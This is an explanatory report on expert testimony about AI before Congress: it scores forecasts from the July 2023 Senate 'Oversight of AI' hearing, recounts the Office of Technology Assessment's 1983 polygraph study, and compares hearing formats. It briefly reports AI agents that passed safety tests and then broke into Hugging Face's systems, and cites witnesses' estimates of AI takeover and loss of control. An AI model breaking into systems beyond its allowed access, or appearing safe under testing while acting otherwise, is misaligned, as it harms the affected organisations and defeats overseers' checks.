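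Research sometimes changes what officials do. When Hjort and colleagues told Brazilian mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, the chance that a municipality would send such letters rose by 10 percentage points. In the United States, Adam Zelizer said on the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that state legislators co-sponsored pending bills more often after he briefed them on those bills. Their office mates also co-sponsored the bills more often, so the information spread beyond the people who had heard it directly. But letters are cheap, and co-sponsoring a bill commits a legislator to much less than voting to regulate a powerful industry. For Congress, *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (2019) concludes from earlier studies that policy analysis reports have had little independent effect on legislators' behavior.

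Uncertainty may also delay action. *Salience, scientific uncertainty, and the agenda-setting power of science* (2021) examined news coverage of genetically modified food labels, vaccination against human papillomavirus and indoor tanning. Lawmakers were less likely to introduce bills when the coverage reported more scientific uncertainty. This gives experts who want a law a reason to hedge less, and companies that don't want one a reason to stress the uncertainty. The finding is only a correlation, though, and lawmakers may have been right to wait until the science was clearer.

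A lawmaker can accept a risk claim without supporting any particular remedy. Leach notes that Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be "a couple of years away", yet he dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen." She attributes this to a belief that AI is inevitable. He may also have judged that a pause lacked the political support to pass, regardless of how dangerous he thought AI was.

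The same gap appeared in September 2026, when the heads of the AI companies suddenly seemed to agree about regulation. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no such agreement among legislators. House Speaker Mike Johnson favored a "partnership" with the companies, while Democrats and AI safety groups feared that talks in the Senate Commerce Committee would let the industry police itself. They could all have accepted the same estimate of the danger and still disagreed about who should have the power to act.

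## How accurate have claims about AI made at hearings proved to be?

Lawmakers have good reason to believe an expert's estimate if that expert's earlier ones were accurate. Accuracy is hard to check for AI hearings because witnesses seldom make claims that later events could contradict.

### How to score a forecast

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a stated confidence and an outcome that people with opposite views of AI would both recognize. For example, a forecast that meets these requirements is "There is a 10% chance that an AI-directed attack will cut off a large city's water for more than a day in 2027."

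The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example makes three forecasts for 2027.

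| Invented forecast | Her probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-directed attack cuts off a large city's water for more than a day | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| An AI-directed attack gets into a water utility's network | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A state bans AI systems from controlling water pumps | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The gaps add up to 0.46, so her score is 0.46 ÷ 3, or about 0.15. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, and someone who called all three events certain would score 0.67.

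A witness can't expect to improve her score by overstating or understating a risk. If she believes an event has a 10% chance of happening, her expected score is 0.09 (lower is better) if she says 10%, 0.13 if she says 30% and 0.10 if she says 0%. The score also rewards distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't, which calibration (the match between stated confidence and results) doesn't measure. If two of twenty possible disasters happen, an expert who gave each a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, while one who correctly predicted with certainty which two would happen scores 0.

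Claims that something "could" or "may" happen can't go into the formula, because they fit any probability above zero. A witness who makes one isn't proved wrong if the event never happens. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that a major AI accident or misuse in the United States "could dissolve our lead" in AI, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. He gave no date or probability, and a lead can shrink for years before everyone agrees that it has dissolved, so nobody will ever be able to mark the claim right or wrong. It was still a sensible warning to give legislators, since he was arguing for safety standards and compared the danger to the way nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

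### Sixteen forecasts from one afternoon

People who pick old predictions from memory tend to pick the ones that now look brilliant or foolish, so the rule for choosing has to be set before anyone checks the outcomes. A simple rule is to include every forecast that witnesses made aloud at a given hearing, whether warning, reassurance or promised benefit. The tables below apply this rule to the July 25, 2023 hearing, the second of the Senate's six "Oversight of AI" hearings. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and professors Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

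A statement counts as a forecast if it concerns what AI would or might do, or lead to, after the day of the hearing. Repeated forecasts count once, and remarks about chips, training costs and existing systems don't count. The wording comes from the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Another reader might merge or split a few of the entries.

| Warning | Stated likelihood | Stated time | Late 2026 |
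|---|---|---|---|
| AI can supply every missing step for a large biological attack (Amodei) | "Substantial risk", later "likely" | 2 to 3 years | Depends on the test |
| AI that acts on its own becomes dangerous (Amodei) | None | Perhaps not "a whole lot more" than 2 to 3 years | Arguably true |
| A system passes safety tests, then proves unsafe (Amodei) | "Probably" | None | True |
| Openly released models become very dangerous (Amodei, Bengio) | "Could" | None | No test named |
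| AI reaches human level (Bengio) | "Could" | A few years to a couple of decades | Open until about 2043 |
| Misuse or bad design of AI causes severe harm (Amodei, Bengio) | "Can", "could" | None | No threshold named |
| Cheaply adapted models make stronger deepfakes and online trolls (Bengio) | "Might" | None | No measure named |
| Short AI-written texts are very hard to identify (Russell) | "Going to be" | None | No measure named |
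| AI disinformation threatens the next election (all three) | None | November 2024 | No outcome named |

| Benefit, reassurance or other effect | Stated likelihood | Stated time | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up medical research and education (Amodei) | "Will" | None | No measure named |
| Things work out well once people can measure AI's dangers (Amodei) | "I feel" | None | No measure named |
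| AI helps to build defenses against rogue AI (Bengio) | "Going to" | None | No measure named |
| The right rules make rogue AI 100 times less likely (Bengio) | "Maybe" | None | No starting figure |
| General AI is worth at least $14 quadrillion (Russell) | "If we succeed" | None | Open |
| AI produces most of America's economic output (Russell) | "If things go as expected" | None | Open |
| Developers build provably safe AI (Russell) | "Will" | "Eventually" | Open |

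None of the 16 forecasts included a probability, so none can be given a Brier score as stated. Four had some indication of time, and all four were warnings. Converting words like "likely" into numbers would make one of the 16 scorable, the forecast about biological attacks.

Two of Amodei's warnings have proved fairly accurate. He said that developers would probably run safety tests, conclude that a system was safe and then find out that it wasn't, "at least once" and perhaps repeatedly. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's Senate testimony, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had reasonable-looking scores on safety tests. The break-in also came three years to the month after Amodei said that risks from autonomous AI might follow soon after biological risks. It is debatable whether those agents were "truly autonomous", the phrase he used.

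None of the 16 forecasts has proved false, but this is weak evidence that the witnesses were accurate. A forecast without a deadline can't be proved false, and only two of the deadlines had clearly passed by late 2026. For one of these, the 2024 election, the witnesses had listed types of disinformation without saying what effect it would have. A list was enough to answer Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had asked them for "immediate threats".

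Claims about benefits were even harder to check than the warnings, in one case because the spoken version left out the timeframe. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that AI "could" greatly accelerate treatments for diseases such as cancer "in the next few years". Aloud, he said more confidently that AI "will" help to accelerate progress in medical research, but he gave no timeframe, although including it would have taken only about a second.

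### Amodei's two to three years

Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Amodei told the senators that some steps required expertise that couldn't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that existing AI systems could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from this that there was a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, or between July 2025 and July 2026.

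The forecast changed several times in a single afternoon.

| Version | Time | Likelihood | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's written testimony | 2 to 3 years | "Substantial risk" | If developers and governments do not put safeguards in place |
| Blumenthal's opening remarks | 2 years, and "it may be shorter" | None | None |
| Amodei's oral statement | 2 to 3 years | "Substantial risk" | None |
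| Amodei's answer to Blumenthal | 2 to 3 years | "Likely" | None |
| Amodei's answer to Hawley | "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" | None for the main years | If nothing restrains what people can do with AI |

The condition matters for scoring. Companies did put safeguards in place, so the public's being unable to get such help from a chatbot would not show that Amodei was wrong. The fair test would be what a model can do with its safeguards switched off.

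The best public evidence comes from Amodei's company, Anthropic. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons, but had not established that the model could do so.

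On a lenient reading, the danger Amodei forecast arrived close to when he predicted, but on a stricter one, being unable to rule out significant help is far from showing that a model can fill in every missing piece. The stricter reading is closer to what he said, though the announcement does support his broader point that the risk would soon be serious. An outside test would be better evidence than an announcement by the company he runs.

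Amodei's choice of words would affect his score as much as the facts. Suppose a scorer takes "substantial risk" to mean 30% and "likely" to mean 70%. If the event happened, the first wording scores 0.49 and the second 0.09. If it didn't, the scores are reversed. Amodei used both phrases within about two hours, perhaps without noticing the difference, and no senator asked him which he meant.

Amodei could have made his claim easy to score without making it much longer. For example, he might have said, "I think there's a 40% chance that by July 2026 a leading model with its safeguards off will get amateurs through every step in a supervised test using harmless materials." The 40% is invented, and he may not have had a figure he trusted. Public testimony on this subject would be limited even if witnesses had more time. Amodei described the research only "at a very coarse level of detail" and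 offered senators a private briefing, presumably because a full account would be dangerous.

### Whose mistake was it?

Anyone who scores testimony has to use the witness's own words. Suppose an engineer testifies that a water outage has a 10% chance of happening, and a senator restates this as a claim that it will happen. If there is no outage, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.01 for the engineer's words and 1 for the senator's, a hundred times larger.

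Before any witness had spoken, Blumenthal shortened Amodei's estimate of two to three years to two and attributed it to "a number of you". He was working from the written testimony, so the five-minute limit did not cause the change. Afterwards, the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported Amodei's fear that this could happen "in as little as two years". That is accurate about the early end of his range, but a reader who remembered only "two years" would have called the forecast a failure in August 2025, when his range still had a year left.

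Bengio's forecast also changed at the hearing, but he was able to correct it. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that human-level AI could come within the next two decades and possibly within a few years. In his oral statement, he said "within a few years or decades", which sets no latest date. Blumenthal then said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away but "perhaps just a couple of years away".

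On that version, the forecast would have come due in July 2025. But Blumenthal then asked each witness a question in turn, and Bengio used his answer to say that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Both the error and the correction came during the question round, and a senator who left after Blumenthal's remark would have missed the correction.

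Some of the vagueness was Bengio's own. His written testimony runs to many pages, so he had room for a number, but he wrote that there was a "significant probability" of superhuman AI being just a few years away, which could mean 10% or 60%. He was more definite about timing in separate written comments to a federal advisory committee on AI, estimating that misuse would directly threaten democracy and national security in one to three years, and that loss of control might come in as little as five, "with great uncertainty".

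Bengio's most numerical claim at the hearing was that the right regulation could make a rogue AI less likely by "maybe a factor of 100". If the starting probability were 10%, it would fall to 0.1%, preventing a catastrophe in about one case out of ten. If it were 1%, it would fall to 0.01%, preventing a catastrophe in about one case out of a hundred. Bengio mentioned his "calculations" but didn't describe them or give the starting probability, though he could have. Blumenthal could have asked for it, but he thanked Bengio and turned to Russell.

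### Forecasts at other hearings

The clearest deadline given at the May 2023 hearing was for IBM's own training program. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Christina Montgomery said that IBM had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030. Anyone can check this in 2030, provided that IBM explains whom it counts as trained. But IBM largely controls whether it meets the target, and the result won't show how well Montgomery understands the risks of AI.

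At the same hearing, Gary Marcus said that artificial general intelligence was not that close and suggested "maybe let's say it's 50 years". His estimate was reassuring compared with the one Bengio gave ten weeks later. It can't be fully tested until 2073, but AI has improved so quickly since the hearing that 50 years now looks much too long. As Hobbhahn pointed out in his testimony, Claude was already leading part of Anthropic's own AI research by 2026. Marcus deserves some credit for signaling with "maybe" that he was guessing. He was surer of his other prediction, that in 20 years people would laugh at how unreliable the AI of 2023 had been.

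Even a forecast that gives an exact date for AGI can't be conclusively checked, because companies define the term differently. Leach notes that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Google's definition refers to mimicking the cognitive abilities of the human brain. A system might meet OpenAI's definition years before anyone agreed that it met Google's.

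Leach quotes William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA, who told the third hearing in the series, in September 2023, that advances already made in AI "will revolutionize" sectors including healthcare, education and climate. Like Russell and Amodei in July, he gave no date or measure of success, so nobody can score this claimed benefit either.

### What 2026 witnesses have predicted

Forecasts from the 2026 hearings are all still unresolved, but some are in better shape for scoring than those from 2023.

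| Witness and hearing | Forecast | Stated likelihood | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, U.S. Senate, September 30 | Companies automate AI research | "About 50%" | End of 2028 |
| Hobbhahn, U.S. Senate, September 30 | Leading companies develop fully automated AI researchers | "Could" | September 2028 |
| Coxon, New York City Council, October 5 | Humanity loses control of AI on the current path | "More likely than not" | None |
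| Turner, New York City Council, October 5 | AI takes over | "Roughly one in three" | None |

Only Kokotajlo's forecast has both a probability and a deadline. Because the probability is 50%, the forecast's squared error will be 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the outcome will provide almost no evidence of his skill. Judging that would require many forecasts, some of them well above or below 50%.

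Even ten forecasts would be too few to judge how well calibrated a witness is. If she gave ten events a 70% chance each, but events of that kind happen only half the time, seven or more would still happen about 17% of the time by luck, making her look well calibrated or even too cautious. Few experts testify often enough to make ten scorable forecasts, so legislators who wanted a track record would have to ask for several at once, probably in writing.

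The 16 forecasts from July 2023 are too few and too vague to show whether AI experts are accurate, or whether those who warn are more accurate than those who reassure. They come from three people, all of whom took the dangers seriously, at a hearing that a chair had called to prepare legislation. They are better evidence of how witnesses talk, and none of them included a numerical probability. If they were a random sample of forecasts at such hearings, this would suggest that fewer than about 17% of forecasts include one. They aren't a random sample, and other hearings in the series could differ, especially the last, where William Saunders and other insiders testified.

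## What did Congress's own technology advisers add to hearings?

At the July 2023 hearing, no senator asked Dario Amodei what probability he meant by "substantial risk". Members of Congress have little time to learn enough about a subject to notice what a forecast leaves out. Until 1995 they could get help from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that Congress created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies.

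From the start, supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment wanted it to help Congress at hearings. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often relied on "the testimony of the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said members needed their own advice so they could "ask sharper questions, demand more precise answers" when agency officials testified. Both remarks appear in the Congressional Research Service's history of the agency, *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

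### How the office worked

The 1972 law put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. OTA's director sat on the board without a vote, and the board's chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. A committee chair could request a study for themselves, the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress could not. Committee chairs therefore still had a large say in what OTA studied, as they do in hearings, but neither party had a majority on the board that oversaw its work.

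OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and Congress capped its staff at 143 employees in the agency's last decade. OTA relied heavily on contractors and outside experts, and produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its main reports set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending one.

Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), a history that Ban and colleagues draw on, explains this restraint as a strategy that came mainly from OTA's position in Congress. In this account, a president's adviser has one employer and can gain by supporting that employer's policies. An office that works for both parties and many committees makes enemies whenever it takes a side, so it does better by staying neutral and useful to all of them. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time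 of OTA's closure, also traces the office's conduct to objections that critics raised before it existed.

### A study of lie detectors

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to give many more federal employees polygraph (lie detector) tests. A March 11 presidential directive let agencies require the tests in leak investigations, and the Defense Department proposed using them to screen people with access to highly classified information. Five weeks before the directive, Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, had asked OTA to review the scientific evidence on whether the tests worked. Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican, supported the request.

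*Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), covered only whether the tests were scientifically valid and left out privacy, ethics and constitutional rights. Its twelve-member advisory panel included the president of a private polygraph firm, a union official, and two psychologists, David Raskin and David Lykken, who had publicly disagreed about how accurate the tests were. More than 40 other people supplied information or reviewed drafts, including staff of the National Security Agency, the FBI, the American Polygraph Association and a civil liberties group. OTA took sole responsibility for the report.

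The Office of Technology Assessment reported averages and ranges for accuracy rather than a single figure, because the studies varied too much.

| Studies of criminal investigations | Guilty people correctly identified | Innocent people wrongly found deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 studies of real cases | 86.3% on average (70.6% to 98.6%) | 19.1% on average (0% to 75%) |
| 14 studies of simulated cases | 63.7% on average (35.4% to 100%) | 14.1% on average (2% to 50.7%) |

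In these figures, OTA counted inconclusive tests as errors, and it said that leaving them out would make the tests look more accurate. OTA found only four studies relevant to screening employees who were not suspected of anything. All four had serious flaws, and none had tested accuracy for the purposes the administration proposed. The CIA said it had classified research that supported its own tests, but OTA did not review that research.

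The strongest argument against screening did not depend on the exact accuracy of the test. Suppose the test is equally accurate for guilty and innocent people. Then:

share of flagged people who are guilty = (g × a) ÷ (g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − a))

Here g is the share of the people tested who are guilty, and a is the accuracy of the test. If half of a small group of suspects are guilty and the test is 99% accurate, 99% of the people it flags will be guilty. If only one employee in 1,000 is guilty, the figure falls to about 9%, because the test flags roughly ten innocent people for every guilty one. The same test could therefore be useful for investigating a few suspects but bad for screening a whole department.

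### The hearing on October 19, 1983

Richard Willard, a Justice Department official, defended the administration's policy before Brooks's subcommittee. Willard (1983), in *Safeguarding National Security Information and Polygraph Examinations of Federal Employees*, said that most studies put accuracy between 70% and 95%, and argued that the government's tests were closer to 95%. He said that government examiners were better trained than the students in some experiments, and that people in real investigations had more to fear from getting caught. This was a reasonable argument about which studies to trust. But he also said "it would appear" that screening would be about as accurate, and OTA had found no research to support that claim.

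John Gibbons, OTA's director, made ten points in a prepared statement of about 740 words, which would have taken about four minutes to read aloud at Daniel Kokotajlo's pace. The journal *Polygraph* printed it after Willard's. Gibbons said that the polygraph detected deception better than chance in criminal investigations, "but with significant error rates", and that earlier reviews had put its accuracy at 64% to 98%. He also said which uses lacked good evidence.

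A member who heard only the two statements might still have favored the official who gave a number over the adviser who wouldn't. The written memorandum showed that Willard's 95% mattered less than it seemed to, because even if it were right, screening a workforce in which one employee in 1,000 was guilty would flag about 50 innocent people for every guilty one.

### What the committee did with the findings

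The House Committee on Government Operations approved its own report, *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), in November. The report devoted about four pages to OTA's study and reproduced one of its calculations about screening. It kept many of OTA's hedges in that discussion but left some out of its findings. Gibbons had called the evidence on screening job applicants and employees "inadequate", while the committee found "no scientific evidence" that screening "of any sort" was valid. The committee recommended that the Defense Department drop its proposal, although OTA had not recommended any policy.

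The committee also repeated a figure that OTA had replaced. Gibbons had said that across 28 studies, the tests correctly identified between 17% and 100% of guilty people. OTA's memorandum, published in November, used 24 studies and gave a range of about 35% to 100%. The committee's report, dated November 22, still gave 17%. Even a careful adviser can put a provisional number on the record at a hearing before the review is finished.

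Five Republicans, including Horton, wrote that OTA's evidence had "persuaded" them that the polygraph was of "highly dubious value" if agencies forced employees to take it or used it without a clear focus. Legislators rarely name the source of a belief so directly, although Horton had supported the study and may already have had doubts about the polygraph. Six other Republicans dissented. They wrote, in almost exactly Willard's words, that there was a "clear scientific consensus" that the tests gave "statistically significant indications" of deception. The claim was correct, but it means only that the tests did better than chance, which OTA had also said about their use in criminal investigations.

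The dissenters' better argument was that the CIA and NSA had long used the polygraph, which suggested to them that it had some practical value. An inaccurate test can still be useful if people confess because they believe it works, and OTA had not studied usefulness. OTA's conclusion about accuracy has held up well. The National Academy of Sciences also questioned polygraph screening in 2002, and the Energy Department stopped using it on applicants and employees without specific cause in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007).

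### An assessment compared with a hearing

| | OTA's polygraph study | A typical hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Who frames the question | The chair, with the senior minority member's support | The chair, then each member in turn |
| Time | Eight and a half months from request to testimony | A few hours, often after a week or more of notice |
| Review | Outside experts comment on drafts | Other witnesses may object, if they get a chance |
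| Disagreement | A range of results, with reasons for the spread | Witnesses who give different answers |

Hearings and assessments differ most in how they treat disagreement. If Raskin and Lykken had appeared as opposing witnesses, members would have had to guess which psychologist to believe. As advisers to the same study, they could challenge its treatment of the evidence before the study reached the committee. In the invented water example, assessment staff could collect all twelve specialists' estimates, find out why one of them says 30%, and give every member the same summary. A senator could then ask a witness who says "it could happen" where her own estimate falls between 2% and 30%.

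An assessment is still political when a committee frames its question. Brooks's committee had already concluded in 1965 and 1976 that the evidence did not support the polygraph, and he asked OTA only about scientific validity. The administration might have preferred a report on whether the tests deterred leaks. OTA still needed the hearing, where members could question Gibbons and Willard in public and the administration could respond to the findings.

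### The arguments over closing OTA

The most common complaint was probably that OTA was too slow. Its full assessments could take 18 months or more because they were broad and had to be reviewed. Robert Walker, one of the six dissenters in 1983 and later chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that too many reports arrived "well after the decisions had been made". Defenders pointed out that OTA also gave briefings, testimony and interim papers during longer studies. The polygraph study arrived in time partly because Brooks had won an amendment that delayed the Defense Department's plan until April 1984.

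Slow studies would be a bigger problem for AI. An 18-month assessment of AI agents that began in May 2025 would have ended in November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A short memorandum like the one on polygraphs would have been more likely to influence the debate, as long as the office kept updating it.

Critics also said OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House in 1995, praised OTA's "invaluable service" but said the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Research Service was busy answering members' requests. Packard also suggested the National Academy of Sciences as a substitute.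 But Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, later argued that the National Academies usually produce a consensus recommendation, while many members want to see the options and decide for themselves.

The charge of bias was more damaging, because OTA's usefulness depended on both parties trusting it. The main dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. A 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's general quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Experts at the missile defense office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the technical accuracy of OTA's study of the plan. Three reviewers chosen by Gibbons defended the study, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defense. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, later said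 it had been clear to OTA that the technology would not work as its supporters claimed, and that OTA had reported this.

An evenly split board can't settle such a dispute. If the shield could not work, any neutral report would have disappointed the president's supporters. But neutrality also requires choosing reviewers whom both sides would accept, and according to Heritage, OTA had not done that. The policy scholar Richard Sclove argued more broadly that OTA's appearance of objectivity hid the value judgments involved in deciding what to study. The narrow polygraph request is an example of such a judgment.

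Cost was a weaker argument for closing OTA entirely. In 1979 senators heard complaints about contract overruns, which OTA attributed mostly to changes in the scope of its studies. In 1995 Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving OTA's work into the Congressional Research Service, which would have cut 50 of its 190 jobs and lowered its budget from $22 million to $15 million. Henry Hyde, a fellow Republican, said that objective advice could save "millions and billions". The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the Research Service, and Congress ended OTA's funding without merging the two. Republican leaders had promised to shrink the government, and OTA's strategy of neutrality may have left it with few members of Congress who felt responsible for defending it.

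### Did committees hear from fewer researchers afterwards?

After OTA closed, committees might have called more outside experts to replace its advisers, or fewer if its staff had been helping them find good witnesses. Ban and colleagues tested this by comparing House committees that had relied heavily on OTA with the rest. Between 1990 and 1995, they counted 55 requests for OTA reports for Energy and Commerce and for Science, Space, and Technology, and they treated those two as the committees that the closure would affect. The Small Business Committee requested one report in the same period.

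Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares two changes:

effect = (change in the two heavy users) − (change in the other committees)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all the committees equally, such as a general loss of interest in research. Ban and colleagues used hearings from 1987 to 2000 and found no sign that the groups were already diverging before 1995. After the closure, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24% in the two committees relative to the others, from a base of 7.3%.

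That is a drop of about 1.8 percentage points, to 5.5%. If a typical hearing had six witnesses, the two committees would have heard one fewer researcher in every nine or ten hearings. The committees also heard fewer witnesses overall at first. That difference soon disappeared, but the loss of researchers continued.

Ban and colleagues infer that OTA's staff helped committees identify scientists and judge competing claims. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration fits this explanation. According to the American Institute of Physics, the study found a "modest gap" in the help available to Congress for finding leading experts, including witnesses. People interviewed for the study wanted a standing list of experts so they would not have to rely on each office's own contacts.

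The estimate rests on only two affected committees, so anything else that happened to them in 1995 could look like an effect of the closure. House leaders cut committee staff at the same time. If the cuts had reduced the share of researchers equally in every committee, the subtraction would remove their effect, but a committee probably depends more on its staff to find a chemist than to find a trade association. Ban and colleagues suggest that the staff cuts may explain why the two committees could not make up for the loss of OTA.

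The new Republican majority also brought new committee chairs. Walker took over the Science Committee in 1995. He had rejected the conclusions that the earlier Democratic majority drew from OTA's polygraph study, and he might have wanted fewer academic witnesses even if OTA had survived.

The mix of witnesses before the Science Committee has also changed a great deal without any advisory office closing. *When We Sideline Science, Our Democracy Suffers*, a Roll Call commentary by two staff members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that academics fell from 33% of the committee's witnesses in 2009–10 to less than 25% in 2011–12. Republicans won the House between those two periods. The group counted witnesses differently from Ban and colleagues, but a swing of more than eight points makes it hard to attribute a 1.8-point effect confidently to OTA. It is plausible that advisers help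 committees find experts, but the comparison supports this only weakly.

### Who advises Congress now

OTA had about 200 staff in 1995, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service had 543 employees and GAO had 3,250, but both cover all areas of government. The Research Service answers questions from members and committees and supplies background on bills. The House's spending bill for 2026 proposed $141.1 million for it, a 3.7% increase, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate appropriators reject House cuts to congressional funding for Capitol Hill operations*.

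GAO, which mainly audits federal programs, is the closest thing to a successor to OTA. In 2001, Congress asked it to try a technology assessment. GAO chose biometrics for border security, consulted 35 outside experts, and published the result in November 2002. It produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019, it set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. That December, Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, said at the committee's *Experts Needed* (2019) hearing that GAO had not filled the gap OTA left.

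House Republicans have since tried twice to cut GAO's budget. In 2025 their spending bill would have reduced it by 49%, according to *Leg Branch Bill Advances in Senate* in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter on Congress. Senate appropriators voted to keep it at $811.9 million (Roll Call, *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts*, 2025), and GAO received roughly that amount for 2026. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $611.9 million for 2027, a cut of about a quarter (Bloomberg Government, *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill*, 2026).

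Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee said the cut would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. An amendment to give GAO more money failed 27 to 33, and by July 30 the Senate committee had not taken up its own bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported that GAO had become a White House target because it was investigating whether the administration had unlawfully withheld federal money. The dispute has little to do with technology, but GAO's science team depends on the same budget, so Congress could lose some of its advice on AI.

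Some offices also get technical help from scientists and engineers on year-long congressional fellowships. A fellow can explain a model's test results to a senator the night before a hearing, which would be hard for GAO. But a fellow usually works for one member or committee and then leaves, so the chair and the senior minority member may not share an adviser. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that legislators need a "broker" who can help them understand "what they're not being told". Without one, according to the article, lobbyists, companies and outside groups fill the gap.

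OTA could return without a new law, because Congress ended its funding but never repealed the 1972 act that created it. The House voted $6 million for it in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025, and that Representative Mark Takano's office later said it planned to reintroduce legislation on the subject. Six million dollars is less than a third of what OTA received in 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* notes that many conservatives still doubt that OTA's model worked and worry about its political baggage.

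In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published two draft bills that avoid reviving OTA by name. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make GAO's science team permanent in law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a congressional science and technology adviser, whose office would direct members' questions to the right experts within Congress and do extra research when nobody else could answer. The second bill comes closer to restoring the help with finding experts that committees may have lost in 1995. Both bills still needed sponsors at the time.

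## Do roundtables, private briefings and open calls for evidence work better?

Bringing back a technology office would take money that both chambers have to approve, but a committee can change the format of its own hearings at almost no cost, sometimes just by agreement between the chair and the senior minority member. Some legislators have held roundtables instead of seating people in rows and asking questions in turn, and others have met experts in private. British committees ask the public for written evidence before they decide whom to question.

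### Sitting around a table

On June 17, 2021, the House's temporary Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress tried a different kind of hearing. Its chair, Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, gave his reasons in remarks printed in the hearing record, *Building a More Civil and Collaborative Culture in Congress* (2022). He said that members at most hearings sit in rows divided by party and stare at the backs of each other's heads, while witnesses sit below them despite often knowing more about the subject. He added that the questions jump from topic to topic because members come and go between hearings, and that "a lot of interesting exchanges get cut short" by the five-minute rule.

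| | Ordinary House hearing | Roundtable of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Seating | Rows, divided by party and seniority | Around a table, with the parties mixed |
| Witnesses' statements | Usually about five minutes each | Five minutes each, plus five to respond to the other witness |
| Questions | Usually one five-minute turn per member | Up to two hours of open discussion with two witnesses |
| Who speaks next | Usually alternates between the parties | Anyone who signals to the chair or vice chair |

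House Rule XI already lets a committee extend the questioning of a witness by up to an hour, as long as the parties get equal time. Kilmer combined the two witnesses' hours and let members move back and forth between them. Members who still wanted their own five minutes could claim them afterwards.

If members talked for half of the two hours, each witness had about 30 minutes for answers, three times as much as in the earlier example with 20 members and five witnesses. Most of the gain comes from inviting fewer witnesses, because 20 ordinary turns would have given two witnesses about 25 minutes each. The roundtable format itself helps by letting an exchange continue. A member who hears "about 10%" can ask what the figure assumes, then ask the other witness whether she agrees.

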